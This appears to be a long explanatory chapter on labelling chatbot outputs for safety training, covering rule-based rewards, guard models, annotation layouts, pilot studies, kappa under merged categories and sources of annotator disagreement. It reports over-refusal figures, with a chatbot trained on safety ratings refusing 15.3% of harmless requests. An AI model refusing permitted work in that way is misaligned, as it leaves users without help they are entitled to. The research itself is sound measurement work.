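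Because the LLM gives each proposition a probability instead of a plain yes or no, the classes have probabilities too. A simplified version has three propositions and three classes. A refusal is ideal if it refuses without judging the user or complying, less good if it refuses but judges the user, and unacceptable if it complies. Suppose the LLM puts the probabilities at 0.9 for "refuses", 0.8 for "judgemental" and 0.1 for "complies". Multiplying the relevant probabilities gives

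- ideal: 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.162
- less good: 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648
- unacceptable: 0.1

Dividing each number by their sum, 0.91, gives 18%, 71% and 11%. The response is probably a judgemental refusal.

During training, a weighted sum of these values is added to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

total reward = helpfulness reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Here each φ is the probability of a proposition or class, and each w is its weight. Mu and colleagues fitted the weights on synthetic examples, aiming to score a better response at least one point higher than a worse one.

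The method still needed human labels, but only for 518 responses, which the researchers used to refine the LLM's instructions. The largest LLM matched the human labels 93.6% of the time on average. It did best on threatening language (99.6%) and worst on whether a response fully complied (82.9%), a small question that still requires judging whether the answer is complete and accurate.

Researchers then compared the resulting chatbots without knowing which was which:

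| Training | Unsafe responses | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 6.4% | 1.9% |
| With annotators' safety ratings | 0% | 15.3% |
| With rule-based rewards | 2.7% | 3.0% |

Mu and colleagues prefer the rule-based chatbot because it best balances the risk of unsafe responses against that of unnecessary refusals, with an F1 of 97.1 compared with 91.7 for the chatbot trained on annotators' ratings. A developer who considers unsafe responses much worse might choose differently.

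### Rules taken from regulations

*BabelSafe* (May 2026) takes its rules from 17 laws, draft laws and official guidelines in 13 jurisdictions. GPT-5 extracted prohibitions and requirements from the original-language text of each article, then grouped them into risk categories with specific rules under each. When the researchers repeated the extraction five times for five of the languages, an average of 98.6% of the rules kept their meaning. Legal professionals and graduate researchers compared the rules with the source texts and found a close match.

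Five LLM annotators then judged whether each prompt or response broke the rule the researchers had generated it for. An item stayed in the benchmark only if at least four of the five agreed. To check the labels, *BabelSafe* drew 80 items in each of 13 language settings and had ten people label each one. On average, they agreed with the benchmark's labels 81.6% of the time.

Agreement might have been lower without the filter, which removed the items the LLMs disagreed on. But many of the remaining items are deliberately borderline, such as harmful requests phrased as professional inquiries. The average does not separate faulty labels from human mistakes.

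A written rule can also go directly to a guard model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, from 2025, reads a policy along with the text it classifies. When given the relevant rule, it detected 72% of the unsafe requests among *BabelSafe*'s disguised requests. The largest Qwen3Guard model, which has fixed categories, detected 4%. Part of the gap arises because some of the regulations concern how companies develop and deploy AI, which ordinary harm categories don't cover. Even with the rule, gpt-oss-safeguard detected only 44% of the unsafe responses in the benchmark.

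### The same definitions on different screens

The layout of the annotation screen can change the labels even when the definitions in the guidelines stay the same. Kern and colleagues tested this with 3,000 tweets and 917 annotators in the United States. Everyone read the same tutorial on hate speech and offensive language, then labelled up to 50 tweets in one of five randomly assigned layouts. Each tweet received three annotations per layout.

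| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Annotators used each label least often when both appeared on one screen. They could select both, but some may have stopped after choosing one. Seeing the labels side by side may also have made them exaggerate the difference between hate speech and offensive language. Kern and colleagues could not separate these explanations, and they regret not testing a single screen with the options reversed. In the last two layouts, annotators used each label less often when it came on their second pass through the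 tweets, which could be a sign of fatigue.

The layouts also affected which tweets received a label. For hate speech, the majority labels from different layouts agreed only moderately, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.48 and 0.60. Some of that disagreement would have occurred even with identical layouts, because a majority of three annotators is unstable. The experiment had no second group using the same layout, so that share is unknown.

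Kern and colleagues next used BERT, a small language model, to train separate classifiers on each layout's labels. They tested them on labels from all five layouts and measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on tweets with the label and the accuracy on tweets without it. For offensive language, the classifier trained on single-screen labels scored 0.772, while the others scored between 0.792 and 0.802. It did worst even on test labels collected with its own layout, so a mismatch between training and test labels cannot explain the result. For hate speech, the scores ranged from 0.681 to 0.704.

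The classifiers' predictions also differed. For offensive language, alpha was 0.86 to 0.90 between any two of the four classifiers trained on other layouts, but 0.68 to 0.75 between any of these and the classifier trained on single-screen labels. As Kern and colleagues suspect, the single screen is probably the most common layout in practice because it takes the fewest clicks.

None of the five layouts was clearly best, and hate speech has no agreed correct labels to judge them against. Kern and colleagues suggest using several layouts within a project, so that the labels do not all share the quirks of a single layout. A developer who wants to track misbehaviour over time should at least keep the mix of layouts constant. Switching from the first layout in the table to the last would have raised the measured share of offensive language by more than seven percentage points for the same tweets.

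## Piloting the scheme and merging confused categories

Guidelines that seem clear to the people who wrote them may still leave annotators unsure which of two categories to choose. The developer can test for this with a pilot, in which a few people independently label a small sample before anyone labels all 10,000 responses. If the annotators keep confusing two categories, the developer can rewrite the definitions, merge the categories, or keep both and have someone check the doubtful cases.

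### The OntoNotes loop

Hovy, Marcus and colleagues (2006), in *OntoNotes*, describe a pilot procedure for labelling word senses, a task in which annotators mark which meaning a word has in a given sentence. They started from WordNet, an electronic dictionary with very fine distinctions that annotators had found hard to apply consistently. WordNet lists 22 senses of the verb *drive*. The OntoNotes team sorted them into broader groups, four of which cover 18 of the senses:

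- operating a vehicle or travelling in one ("drive a truck")
- forcing someone or something into a position or state ("drive a nail", "drives me mad")
- putting energy into something ("driving away at his thesis")
- hitting an object so that it moves fast ("drive a golf ball")

The team repeated the same steps for each word:

1. Two or three people group the fine senses and write definitions and comments.
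2. Two annotators independently label 50 sentences containing the word.
3. The team calculates their agreement and draws up a confusion matrix.
4. If agreement is below 90%, a linguist revises or clarifies the groups, and annotators try again.
5. Once the groups pass, annotators use them for the rest of the corpus.

Brown, Rood and Palmer add in *Number or Nuance* that each revision was tested on new sentences, and that the third version went into use whether or not it reached the 90% target. By 2009, the project had grouped about 2,000 verbs, and pairs of annotators had labelled them with at least 87% agreement.

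The linguist can use the confusion matrix to decide what to revise. Two annotators might, for example, disagree on ten of the 50 sentences. If all ten disagreements involve the same two groups, one better definition might be enough. If they involve many different groups, the annotators may need more training, or the sentences may give too little context.

Hovy and colleagues report that annotators' productivity at least tripled with the grouped senses. They do not explain how they measured this or whether they counted the time spent grouping the senses. Some increase is plausible, since annotators can choose among a handful of groups faster than among 22 senses.

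A scheme can pass the 90% test without being useful. *Drive* has the same label in "drive a nail" and "drives me mad", so the label would not help a translator whose language uses different verbs for the two. The OntoNotes team partly guarded against this by having someone check that each group fitted a single place in an ontology, a large network of concepts.

A safety pilot needs more than 50 examples. The OntoNotes groupings that Brown and colleagues studied had about six senses per verb, so 50 sentences provided about eight per sense. Averaging eight examples for each of 14 harm categories would take about 110 unsafe responses. Because only one in ten of the developer's responses is unsafe, a random sample would need about 1,100 responses to include that many.

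An enriched sample, with a deliberately high share of unsafe responses, saves most of this work. Abdelnasser and colleagues used one to check guard models against human labels. They drew the same number of responses for each of 12 categories, and about half of each batch had been flagged as unsafe by at least one guard model. People judged 42% of the sample unsafe. In the full collection, Qwen3Guard labelled only 4% to 20% of responses unsafe or controversial, depending on the chatbot. Including unflagged responses matters because guard models may miss the cases that annotators also find difficult.

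### Too many options, or too subtle a difference?

Annotators may struggle with a fine-grained scheme because its list of categories is too long or because the categories are too alike. A long list could be split across several screens, but this would not help annotators who cannot tell two similar categories apart.

Brown and colleagues designed three experiments to separate these explanations. They chose 40 verbs, with about 70 sentences for each. WordNet lists eight senses of *control*, including exercising authority over something and influencing it skilfully. OntoNotes lists only two: exercising power or keeping something within limits, and checking something against a standard.

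In the first experiment, pairs of annotators labelled the same sentences with either the fine or the coarse senses. Earlier comparisons had used different words or different texts for the two schemes, or had used a program to derive the coarse labels from the fine ones.

The second experiment kept the fine senses but shortened the list. For each verb, Brown and colleagues took the 35 sentences that used its most common coarse sense. One pair of annotators chose from all the verb's fine senses, while another pair saw only the fine senses within that coarse sense. The short list therefore always included suitable options and left out the clearly wrong ones.

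| Senses offered | Sentences | Average number of senses | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine, full list | All | 14.6 | 56% |
| Coarse | All | 6.2 | 91% |
| Fine, full list | Most common coarse sense only | 14.6 | 59% |
| Fine, short list | Most common coarse sense only | 5.6 | 53% |

Shortening the list of senses did not improve agreement. Agreement was six points lower with the short list, though that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19). Annotators could probably already rule out the clearly wrong senses on the full list, and with the short list they still had to choose among the similar ones.

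The third experiment compared the short list of fine senses with the coarse senses. The two had almost the same average number of options, but agreement was 53% with the fine senses and 91% with the coarse ones. Subtler distinctions between senses lowered agreement, while the number of options had no detectable effect.

The size of the effect is less certain. After adjusting for the number of senses, Brown and colleagues estimate that coarse senses raise agreement by 16.2 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.3 in the third. The 19.3-point estimate is hard to reconcile with a gap of 38 points between two lists of nearly equal length. It is almost exactly half the gap, as it would be if the researchers had coded fine and coarse senses as −1 and 1 and reported the regression coefficient without doubling it. In that case, the adjusted effects would be about 32 and 39 points.

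The comparison also favoured the coarse senses because linguists had already revised them in the OntoNotes loop until annotators agreed, whereas nobody had revised the WordNet senses for this purpose. Some of the gain may therefore come from better definitions rather than broader categories. The combined effect is still encouraging for a developer deciding whether to run a pilot.

These results suggest that showing annotators fewer options in a follow-up question, such as the one that separates three kinds of sexual content after a broad first choice, will not by itself make them more consistent. The definitions on the second screen have to make the differences between the options clearer. The results may not carry over from verb senses to harm categories, so the developer could include a small version of the second experiment in the pilot.

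### Why longer lists still tend to have lower agreement

Bayerl and Paul, in *What Determines Inter-Coder Agreement in Manual Annotations?*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They combined 346 agreement percentages from 96 studies in three fields: word senses, intonation and phonetic transcription. Seven factors were associated with agreement:

- the field
- the number of categories
- the number of annotators
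- whether the annotators had training
- how intensive the training was
- the purpose of the annotation
- the method of calculating agreement

Agreement was lower in studies with more categories, both overall (standardised coefficient −0.28) and within each of the three fields. The overall coefficient means that the number of categories alone accounts for about 8% of the variation in agreement. A table in the paper gives the coefficient as −0.09, but its rows for categories and annotators appear to be swapped.

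Both findings can be true because Brown and colleagues varied the number of senses while keeping them equally fine-grained, whereas Bayerl and Paul compared schemes that other researchers had designed. Expanding a scheme from five categories to 20 usually involves dividing existing categories, so the new ones are more alike. Bayerl and Paul say they did not separate the size of a scheme from the similarity of its categories.

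Bayerl and Paul also measured agreement in raw percentages, which chance raises more when there are fewer categories. Two people choosing at random agree half the time with two equally common labels but only one time in 20 with 20 labels. Bayerl and Paul expect that kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, might show a smaller effect of the number of categories, or none, except where categories are hard to distinguish. Their advice to use few categories is therefore broader than their evidence supports, since a list of 14 clearly different harms may work better than a list of four that overlap.

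Agreement can vary widely between lists of similar length. In *Word Sense Annotation of Polysemous Words by Multiple Annotators*, a smaller study by Passonneau, Salleb-Aoussi and colleagues, five or six trained students labeled 100 sentences for each of ten words. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.68 for the noun *time*, which has ten senses, and 0.37 for the verb *say*, which has 11. Across the ten words, the correlation between number of senses and agreement was −0.38, in the same direction as Bayerl and Paul's result. Passonneau and colleagues conclude that the number of senses does not explain agreement, but ten words are too few to rule out a real effect.

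Passonneau and colleagues used the definitions and examples in WordNet to calculate which pairs of senses were unusually similar. Among the three nouns, those with a larger share of such pairs had higher agreement, so the study also does not confirm that similar senses lower agreement. Three nouns are too few to prove much, but the result is a reason to measure confusion in a pilot instead of predicting it from the wording of the definitions.

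### What merging does to kappa

Suppose the developer's pilot uses an enriched sample of 100 responses and three labels: safe, harassment and hate. Annotators A and B produce this confusion matrix:

| | B: safe | B: harassment | B: hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: safe** | 60 | 2 | 0 |
| **A: harassment** | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| **A: hate** | 0 | 8 | 10 |

The two annotators agreed on 80 responses, and kappa is 0.63. Most of the disagreements were between harassment and hate. Both annotators chose one of these two labels for 36 responses, but they chose the same one for only 20. Kappa for those 36 is 0.11, which means they agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

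Merging harassment and hate raises kappa to 0.92, while merging safe and harassment lowers it to 0.46. Warrens (2010) proved in *Cohen's Kappa Can Always Be Increased and Decreased by Combining Categories* that, apart from trivial cases, three or more categories always include a pair whose merger raises kappa and another whose merger lowers it.

The reason is easiest to see if kappa is written in terms of disagreement:

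kappa = 1 − D/E

Here D is the share of responses on which the annotators disagree, and E is the share expected by chance. Both are sums over pairs of categories. Merging two categories removes their disagreements, *d*, from D and the corresponding chance disagreements, *e*, from E. Kappa therefore rises if *d*/*e* is greater than D/E and falls if it is smaller. Since D/E is a weighted average of the ratios for all the pairs, at least one pair's ratio is above D/E and at least one is below it, unless all the ratios are equal.

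| Pair | Observed disagreement | Expected by chance | Ratio | Kappa after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment and hate | 16% | 7.2% | 2.22 | 0.92 |
| Safe and harassment | 4% | 24.8% | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| Safe and hate | 0% | 22.3% | 0 | 0.38 |
| All pairs | 20% | 54.3% | 0.37 | 0.63 (no merger) |

In this example, the merger that raises kappa also looks sensible, because it loses little of the information that the annotators could reproduce. A's label carries 0.76 bits of information about B's label before the merger and 0.72 bits after it. Merging safe and harassment instead would leave only 0.12 bits.

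But relying on the same calculation can lead to an absurd scheme. Suppose the labels in another pilot are safe, harassment and dangerous medical advice. The annotators agree on 50 safe responses, 15 cases of harassment and five of dangerous advice. They split between safe and dangerous advice on 26 responses, 13 each way, and between safe and harassment on four, two each way. Kappa is 0.42. Merging dangerous advice with safe raises it to 0.86.

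The developer would then have a consistent scheme that approves dangerous medical advice. Measuring information would not prevent this, because the merger reduces the information only from 0.45 to 0.43 bits. Both measures depend on what the annotators can currently tell apart, and neither reflects what happens to a patient who follows the advice. The high rate of confusion here is a reason to rewrite the definition or hire annotators with medical training.

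Kappa also depends on how common each label is. If the first pilot had included another 280 easy responses that both annotators labeled safe, the share of unsafe labels would have fallen to 10%, as in the full dataset. Kappa for the three labels would have risen from 0.63 to 0.72, even though the annotators would have been no better at distinguishing harassment from hate.

For similar reasons, the developer cannot compare a two-label scheme with a twelve-label scheme using kappa alone. If annotators agree on 95% of responses and each calls 90% of them safe, kappa is 0.72. If they agree on only 90% but each use all twelve labels equally often, kappa is 0.89. The refusal and safety labels collected by Abdelnasser and colleagues showed the same kind of reversal.

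### Testing a merger on new responses

The kappa of 0.92 for the merged scheme is a prediction, because no annotator has used the merged label yet. It may also be too optimistic, because the developer chose which categories to merge after seeing where the annotators disagreed.

Brown and colleagues make this objection to a 1999 experiment by Ng, Lim and Foo. Two sets of annotators had labelled 191 nouns and verbs with WordNet senses and agreed 57% of the time. An algorithm then merged each word's senses to remove disagreements until kappa for that word reached 0.80. People who looked at some of the merged senses found that they belonged together, but nobody used the merged senses to label sentences. The high kappa came from the algorithm's stopping rule, so it was not evidence that annotators could apply the new senses.

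Taken to its limit, this method merges everything into one category, on which annotators always agree. Well before that point, it can lead developers to merge categories because of chance disagreements. A list of 14 categories has 91 possible pairs. If 20 disagreements fell among these pairs at random, there would be about a 90% chance that at least one pair would occur more than once. Merging that pair would improve agreement on the pilot, but disagreements in the next sample would mostly involve other pairs.

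The remedy is to have annotators label new responses with the revised scheme, as OntoNotes did after each revision. Ideally, some of these annotators would be people who did not take part in the earlier rounds. People who spent an afternoon discussing harassment and hate may agree because they remember the discussion, while those who label the thousands of remaining responses may have only the written guidelines.

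A scheme can still pass or fail by luck on a new sample. If annotators using a scheme would agree on 85% of responses in the long run, they would reach 90% agreement on about 22% of random samples of 50. A better scheme, with a long-run rate of 92%, would fall short of 90% on about 21% of such samples. With 200 responses, the weaker scheme would pass only about 3% of the time, but the better one would still fail about 12% of the time.

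Repeated attempts give a weak scheme more chances to pass. With two independent samples of 50, a scheme with 85% agreement has a 39% chance of passing at least once, even if nobody improves it between attempts. The developer should therefore set aside one more sample that isn't used to choose the scheme, and report the agreement on that sample.

A fixed agreement target can also affect what researchers publish. In Bayerl and Paul's analysis, average agreement was 86% in studies that produced data for automatic annotation and 74% in studies of reliability itself. They suggest that projects work on agreement until they reach the level their field expects. Many of the reliability studies also used untrained annotators, so targets don't explain the whole gap. Still, a reported 90% may partly reflect when a team stopped revising, so it is more informative when reported with the number of revisions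 and the initial agreement.

### Reasons to keep a confused category

Before merging two categories, the developer should read the responses on which annotators disagreed. In the first pilot, A and B disagreed on whether 16 responses were harassment or hate. Suppose 12 of these insult one person and mention that person's nationality, and the guidelines do not cover this case. The developer could add a rule that an insult counts as hate if it attacks someone because of their nationality, and as harassment if it only mentions the nationality in passing.

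If the rule settles all 12, with six going to each category, agreement rises from 80% to 92% and kappa from 0.63 to 0.85. That kappa is close to the merged scheme's 0.92, and the developer can still tell harassment from hate. Like the merger, the rule needs testing on new responses, since it was written to fit these 16.

The direction of the disagreements can help identify their cause. A and B each chose hate eight times when the other chose harassment, which suggests that both found the boundary unclear. If A had chosen hate all 16 times, A would probably have been using a broader definition of hate than B, and the developer could clarify the guidelines or retrain one of them.

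Sometimes a single annotator causes much of the disagreement. For the adjective *long*, Passonneau and colleagues found that one annotator often marked phrases such as "in the long term" as fixed expressions with meanings of their own, while the others gave *long* its ordinary sense. This annotator joined the project much later and probably had different training. Excluding their labels raised alpha from 0.67 to 0.80. Merging senses of *long* would have discarded distinctions that the other five annotators could apply well.

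Training annotators may be an alternative to merging categories. Average agreement in Bayerl and Paul's analysis was 86% for intensively trained annotators, 75% for those with little training and 70% for those with none. Only five studies reported intensive training, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

A rare but serious category may be worth keeping even if training and better definitions do not reduce the confusion. Suppose annotators often confuse the ten unsafe responses with workable weapon instructions, from the earlier example, with general discussion of weapons. Merging the two categories would hardly change overall agreement, but it would hide the ten responses the developer most needs to find.

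An ordinary pilot provides little information about such a category. A random sample of 50 unsafe responses would have a 60% chance of containing none of the ten. The developer would have to search for candidates to add to the pilot, for example with a guard model or a list of chemical names. Even then, an agreement figure from ten examples would be very uncertain.

The developer can keep the category without relying on ordinary annotators to decide exactly what belongs in it. Annotators could mark every response that might contain weapon instructions, and a specialist could decide which ones do. If annotators marked 40 of 10,000 responses, the specialist would read only those 40. Annotators would have to mark doubtful cases too, because the specialist would never see a response they left unmarked.

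Merging is more reasonable when annotators still confuse the categories after a revision and nobody would treat the two kinds of response differently. The merged category needs its own definition. When Abdelnasser and colleagues converted one dataset to the MLCommons list, they moved its insults, bias and attacks on identity into the hate speech category. An ordinary insult did not fit that list's definition of hate speech, so people later had to check for such mismatches. If the developer merges harassment and hate, a name such as "abuse of a person or group" would cover both, and annotators would not have to guess whether an insult without prejudice counts.

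## Finding out why annotators disagree

A confusion matrix shows which labels annotators confuse, but not why. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for jokes about disabled people, and it replies, "Let's talk about something else. Have you seen any good films lately?" Six annotators mark the reply safe and four mark it unsafe. Oesterling and colleagues distinguish three causes of such disagreement, and any of them could explain the four votes:

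| Cause | Why the annotator chose "unsafe" | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood task | Rated the user's request instead of the reply | Training, and checks against known answers |
| Unclear wording | Found nothing in the guidelines about changing the subject, and guessed | Rewriting the guidelines |
| Different values | Believes that a chatbot condones such a request if it doesn't object | A decision about whose view counts |

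Choosing the wrong remedy wastes effort. A clearer definition of "unsafe" won't help an annotator who rated the wrong text, and more training won't change the mind of one who understood the task. A majority vote would record the reply as safe in all three cases, so the developer wouldn't learn why the annotators disagreed.

The developer could remind the four annotators that the label covers only the reply. Anyone who now chooses "safe" had probably misunderstood the task. The developer could then add a rule that changing the subject is acceptable, and see who else switches to "safe". But the developer couldn't tell from this second step whether those annotators had found the wording unclear or had different values, because annotators can apply a rule they disagree with, as some of those with detailed guidelines probably did in Röttger and colleagues' experiment. The developer would also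 have to ask the annotators whether they think the rule is right.

Clarifying a clause can involve a choice of values. "Changing the subject is acceptable" and "the chatbot must openly decline" are equally clear, but choosing either means adopting some annotators' view over others'. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a principle from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, that outputs should "encourage freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Any more precise version has to favour somebody's understanding of freedom or equality. Some clarifications are more neutral, such as "Rate only the chatbot's last message", which specifies what to read without changing the standard for judging it.

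### Many ratings of the same conversations

With two or three labels per response, it is hard to tell a shared point of view from one person's mistake. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues therefore had 123 people in the United States rate the same 350 conversations (*DICES Dataset*, 2023). In each conversation, a person had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. Raters answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to 16 questions about the chatbot's last response, covering harmful content, bias, misinformation, political affiliation and other policy violations.

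A program then gave each response an overall verdict, which was unsafe if any answer was "yes" and unsure if there was no "yes" but at least one "unsure". This rule makes the verdict sensitive to mistaken answers. If a rater wrongly answered "yes" 1% of the time, independently on each question, the program would record 15% of harmless responses as unsafe.

Aroyo and colleagues dropped 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The other 104 rated just over 60% of the responses safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure. Latine raters agreed with one another most by a measure of inter-rater reliability, but White raters agreed most by the share of people choosing the most popular answer, so it is hard to say which group was most united.

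The raters also differed from the company's own trust and safety experts. An expert labelled each conversation, and five others verified the label. The expert label differed from the raters' majority on 34% of the conversations. In 30% the expert chose unsafe and the majority chose safe, and in 4% it was the other way round. A developer using the expert labels would therefore measure a share of unsafe responses 26 percentage points higher than one using the raters' majority. Some of the gap may come from the experts' knowledge of the policy, since they also write the guidelines for raters.

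### Inferring reasons from safe/unsafe labels

The obvious way to learn why annotators chose a label is to ask them. But explanations take time to write, and psychologists have found that people often misreport how they reached a decision. Oesterling and colleagues instead try to infer the reasons from the labels. They call the result an Annotator Policy Model, and build it in four steps:

1. GPT-4o lists the words and phrases in BeaverTails that are relevant to safety. After removing near-duplicates and grouping related terms, the researchers have 483 concepts. "Bullets" and "gunpowder", for example, become "ammunition".
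2. A program compares each text with the concepts and records which ones are present, about ten per text. It does not record whether the mention is harmful.
3. For each annotator, another program fits a simple model that predicts the annotator's safe or unsafe labels from the concepts.
4. The researchers compare the models. If a rule appears in one annotator's model but not in another's, the two may be applying the policy differently.

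The simple model can be a list of rules. One list, fitted to GPT-4o's own labels, predicts "unsafe" if a text mentions weaponry, or if it mentions both death and ways of taking drugs. The alternative is a weighted sum:

probability of "unsafe" = σ(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

Each x is 1 if a concept is present and 0 if not, each w is the concept's weight, and σ again turns the total into a value between 0 and 1. For GPT-4o, weaponry has a weight of 1.33 and explosives 0.99. If b were −2, a text with neither would have a 12% probability of being called unsafe, a text with only weaponry 34%, and a text with both 58%. The weights can't be negative, so both versions treat a text as safe unless it contains a concept that raises the probability of it being called unsafe.

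Oesterling and colleagues first tested the method on five LLM annotators. They report accuracy above 80%, but this holds for only some of the five. On labels held out from fitting, accuracy was 71% to 83% for the part of BeaverTails about drugs and weapons, and 74% to 80% for WildGuardMix. Despite this accuracy, the rule lists identified only 48% to 62% of the WildGuardMix texts that the annotators had called unsafe.

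In a second test, the researchers created the disagreement themselves, so they knew its cause. They had GPT-4o play two annotators, telling it to treat weapons as safe when playing "Alice" and drugs as safe when playing "Bob". The comparison recovered this difference, as the concepts found only in Alice's model all concerned drugs and those found only in Bob's all concerned weapons.

The third test was counterfactual and examined how the annotator would label a slightly different text. GPT-4o edited unsafe texts to remove the concepts that the fitted model relied on, for instance by changing instructions for posting a bomb to instructions for posting a gift. If those concepts had driven the original label, the annotator should now choose "safe". The model and the annotator gave the same label to most of the edited texts. This is decent evidence that the concepts matter, but an edit can change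 more than one thing at once, and sometimes GPT-4o only added a note that the text was fictional.

### What the inferred rules showed about people

For the human ratings in DICES, Oesterling and colleagues made a new list of concepts. It includes what the user and the chatbot do, such as "model: changing the subject", because raters had to distinguish a harmful request from a harmful reply. The researchers fitted rules to each person's overall verdicts and compared them with rules fitted to the expert labels. They describe three patterns:

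- Some raters called a safe reply unsafe when the user had said something harmful. The researchers consider this a misunderstanding of the task.
- Some called it unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The policy did not say whether that was enough.
- Some objected when the chatbot asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic, which could encourage the user to go on. The policy was unclear here too.

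They also fitted rules to the majority verdict within each demographic group. In one conversation, the user claims that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot talks kindly about the wonders of nature and asks whether the user has seen Mount Everest. Most millennials rated this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another, the chatbot suggests tea for a cough, and raters with a college degree were more likely to object than those without. The researchers caution that these differences don't show that age or education causes a judgement, and can't be used to predict what any individual will think.

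### How far the inference can be trusted

The reasons in these models are much more specific than the labels they are based on, and different reasons can produce the same labels. If weapons and threats always occur together in a dataset, no number of safe/unsafe labels will show which of them an annotator objects to.

The published rules contain a likely example. For both GPT-4o and Qwen3-4b, the rule lists for WildGuardMix predict "unsafe" for any text about vaccination. It is very unlikely that either LLM judged texts that way. Only 0.5% of the texts involve vaccination, and most of those probably contained misinformation about vaccines. Similarly, if an annotator reacts to something not on the list of concepts, such as a sneering tone, the program can only attribute the labels to listed concepts that tend to accompany it.

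Even a correct rule may not reveal the cause of a disagreement. The rule "Unsafe if the user makes a hateful request" fits an annotator who rated the wrong text, but it also fits one who read the reply carefully and thought the chatbot should have objected. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their models show what annotators disagree about but not why. Their division of the DICES patterns into misunderstanding and ambiguity is therefore their own plausible interpretation.

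Some of the patterns may not reflect anyone's reasoning. Oesterling and colleagues analysed 43,050 ratings from 123 people, which matches the size of DICES before 19 unreliable raters were removed and suggests that their ratings were included. The method fits a model even to someone who clicks "yes" at random. The comparison also looked for rules that raters had and experts lacked, so it highlights cases where raters were stricter, although the expert was usually stricter when the expert and the majority differed.

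DICES would allow a more direct check, because it includes the answers to all 16 questions. If an annotator's inferred rule concerns false claims, that annotator should also have answered "yes" to the question about misinformation on the same conversations. A developer who has only safe/unsafe labels can treat the inferred rules as hypotheses and ask the annotators about a few of them.

### Who the raters are and what they read

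Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) used a much finer scale in *PLURIHARMS* to look for the sources of disagreement. They asked 100 people in the United States to rate 150 prompts from 0 to 100. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale, and a request for help with trafficking children marked the top. Raters also answered questions about their background, moral values, empathy and experience of abuse online.

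The prompts were chosen to be hard to judge. An LLM wrote 11 versions of each of 5,692 existing prompts, ranging from harmless to plainly harmful. A program then picked 150 of the 62,612 versions, favouring the middle of the range while covering many topics. Annotators disagreed most about prompts whose intended harmfulness was in the middle of the range or somewhat above it. One such prompt asked which tools the academic literature most often mentions in cases of self-harm.

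To see what explained the ratings, the researchers fitted statistical models to different sets of characteristics:

| Characteristics | Share of the variation in ratings explained |
|---|---|
| Content of the prompt | 27.3% |
| Traits of the rater | 2.3% |
| Traits of the rater and their combinations | 6.9% |

Prompts about immediate, tangible dangers, such as harm to children, got higher ratings. People who had experienced more abuse online or used social media more also gave higher ratings, while more educated, male or liberal raters tended to give lower ones. Race, income, religion and sexual orientation had no clear effect on their own. Li, Mire and colleagues point out that raters' traits could not have explained much here, because the prompts differed far more than the raters did. Still, a developer could not predict a person's ratings well from age, education and politics alone.

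Past ratings predict a person's ratings better than the questionnaire does. When GPT-4.1 was given one person's ratings of 100 prompts, its predictions of that person's ratings of the other 50 were off by an average of 20 points, compared with 25 when it was given only the average ratings. People evidently differ in stable ways that the questionnaire mostly missed. However, some of these differences may only be habits in using the scale, since a strict rater and a lenient one can still agree about which prompts are worse.

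### What annotators wrote when they had room to explain

Both studies asked people questions that the researchers had chosen. *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) also gave annotators an optional comment box. Its 637 annotators each rated about 50 AI-generated images from a set of 1,000 that came with the prompts used to make them. They rated how harmful they found each image, guessed how harmful others would find it, and chose reasons such as violence, sexual content or stereotypes. They left 5,372 comments.

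In their comments, annotators described several harms that the guidelines did not cover. They mentioned fear 233 times, more than any other emotion, often about images they had not marked as harmful under any category. Some comments concerned distorted faces and bodies. Developers usually consider these a fault in image quality, but annotators called them disturbing, and one took a distorted face as a sign of pain. Annotators also objected when an image did not match its prompt.

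Other comments showed that some annotators had misunderstood the task. The instructions told them to focus on the image, but many judged the prompt as well, just as some DICES raters judged the user. The two can be hard to separate. Most annotators marked an image made from the prompt "Red paint over man sleeping" as violent because the paint looked like blood, but one commented that it is paint according to the description and that context is needed. Guidelines would have to specify whether annotators may use the prompt to interpret the image.

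The word "harmful" also doesn't specify who might be harmed. On a scale from 0 to 4, White annotators gave average ratings of 0.70 for harm to themselves and 1.04 for harm to others, while Black annotators gave 1.09 and 1.23. Nobody told either group who the "others" were, so annotators may have imagined different people. Specifying the audience in the question would remove this ambiguity.

Comments are not a representative sample of opinion. A third of the annotators left none, while 90 people each left more than 20, and so wrote at least 35% of the total. Comments are therefore more useful for finding gaps in the guidelines than for counting how many people share a concern. The developer could limit the extra work by asking for a reason only when two annotators disagree. Two annotators who disagreed about safety on 800 of the 10,000 responses would write 1,600 short explanations instead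 of 20,000.

### Turning several judgements into one label

Whatever the causes, the developer has to decide what to store. For the reply about films, which six annotators marked safe and four marked unsafe, there are four main options:

| Method | What the developer stores | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Safe | The four dissenting votes |
| Adjudication | The reviewer's decision, ideally with a reason | The original votes, unless someone keeps them |
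| Distribution of labels | 60% safe, 40% unsafe | Who gave which vote |
| Models of individuals | A predicted label for each person or group | Views that the model predicts badly |

Majority voting works well if annotators' errors are independent and most annotators are right. It does not help if most of them misread the task in the same way, and it always overrules a minority with different values. Adjudication can deal with both problems, because the reviewer can reread the guidelines and consider the arguments. Wang, Díaz and colleagues describe an earlier project in which annotators justified their ratings in writing and arbitrators settled the disagreements. But if the disagreement is about values, adjudication replaces several people's opinions with one person's.

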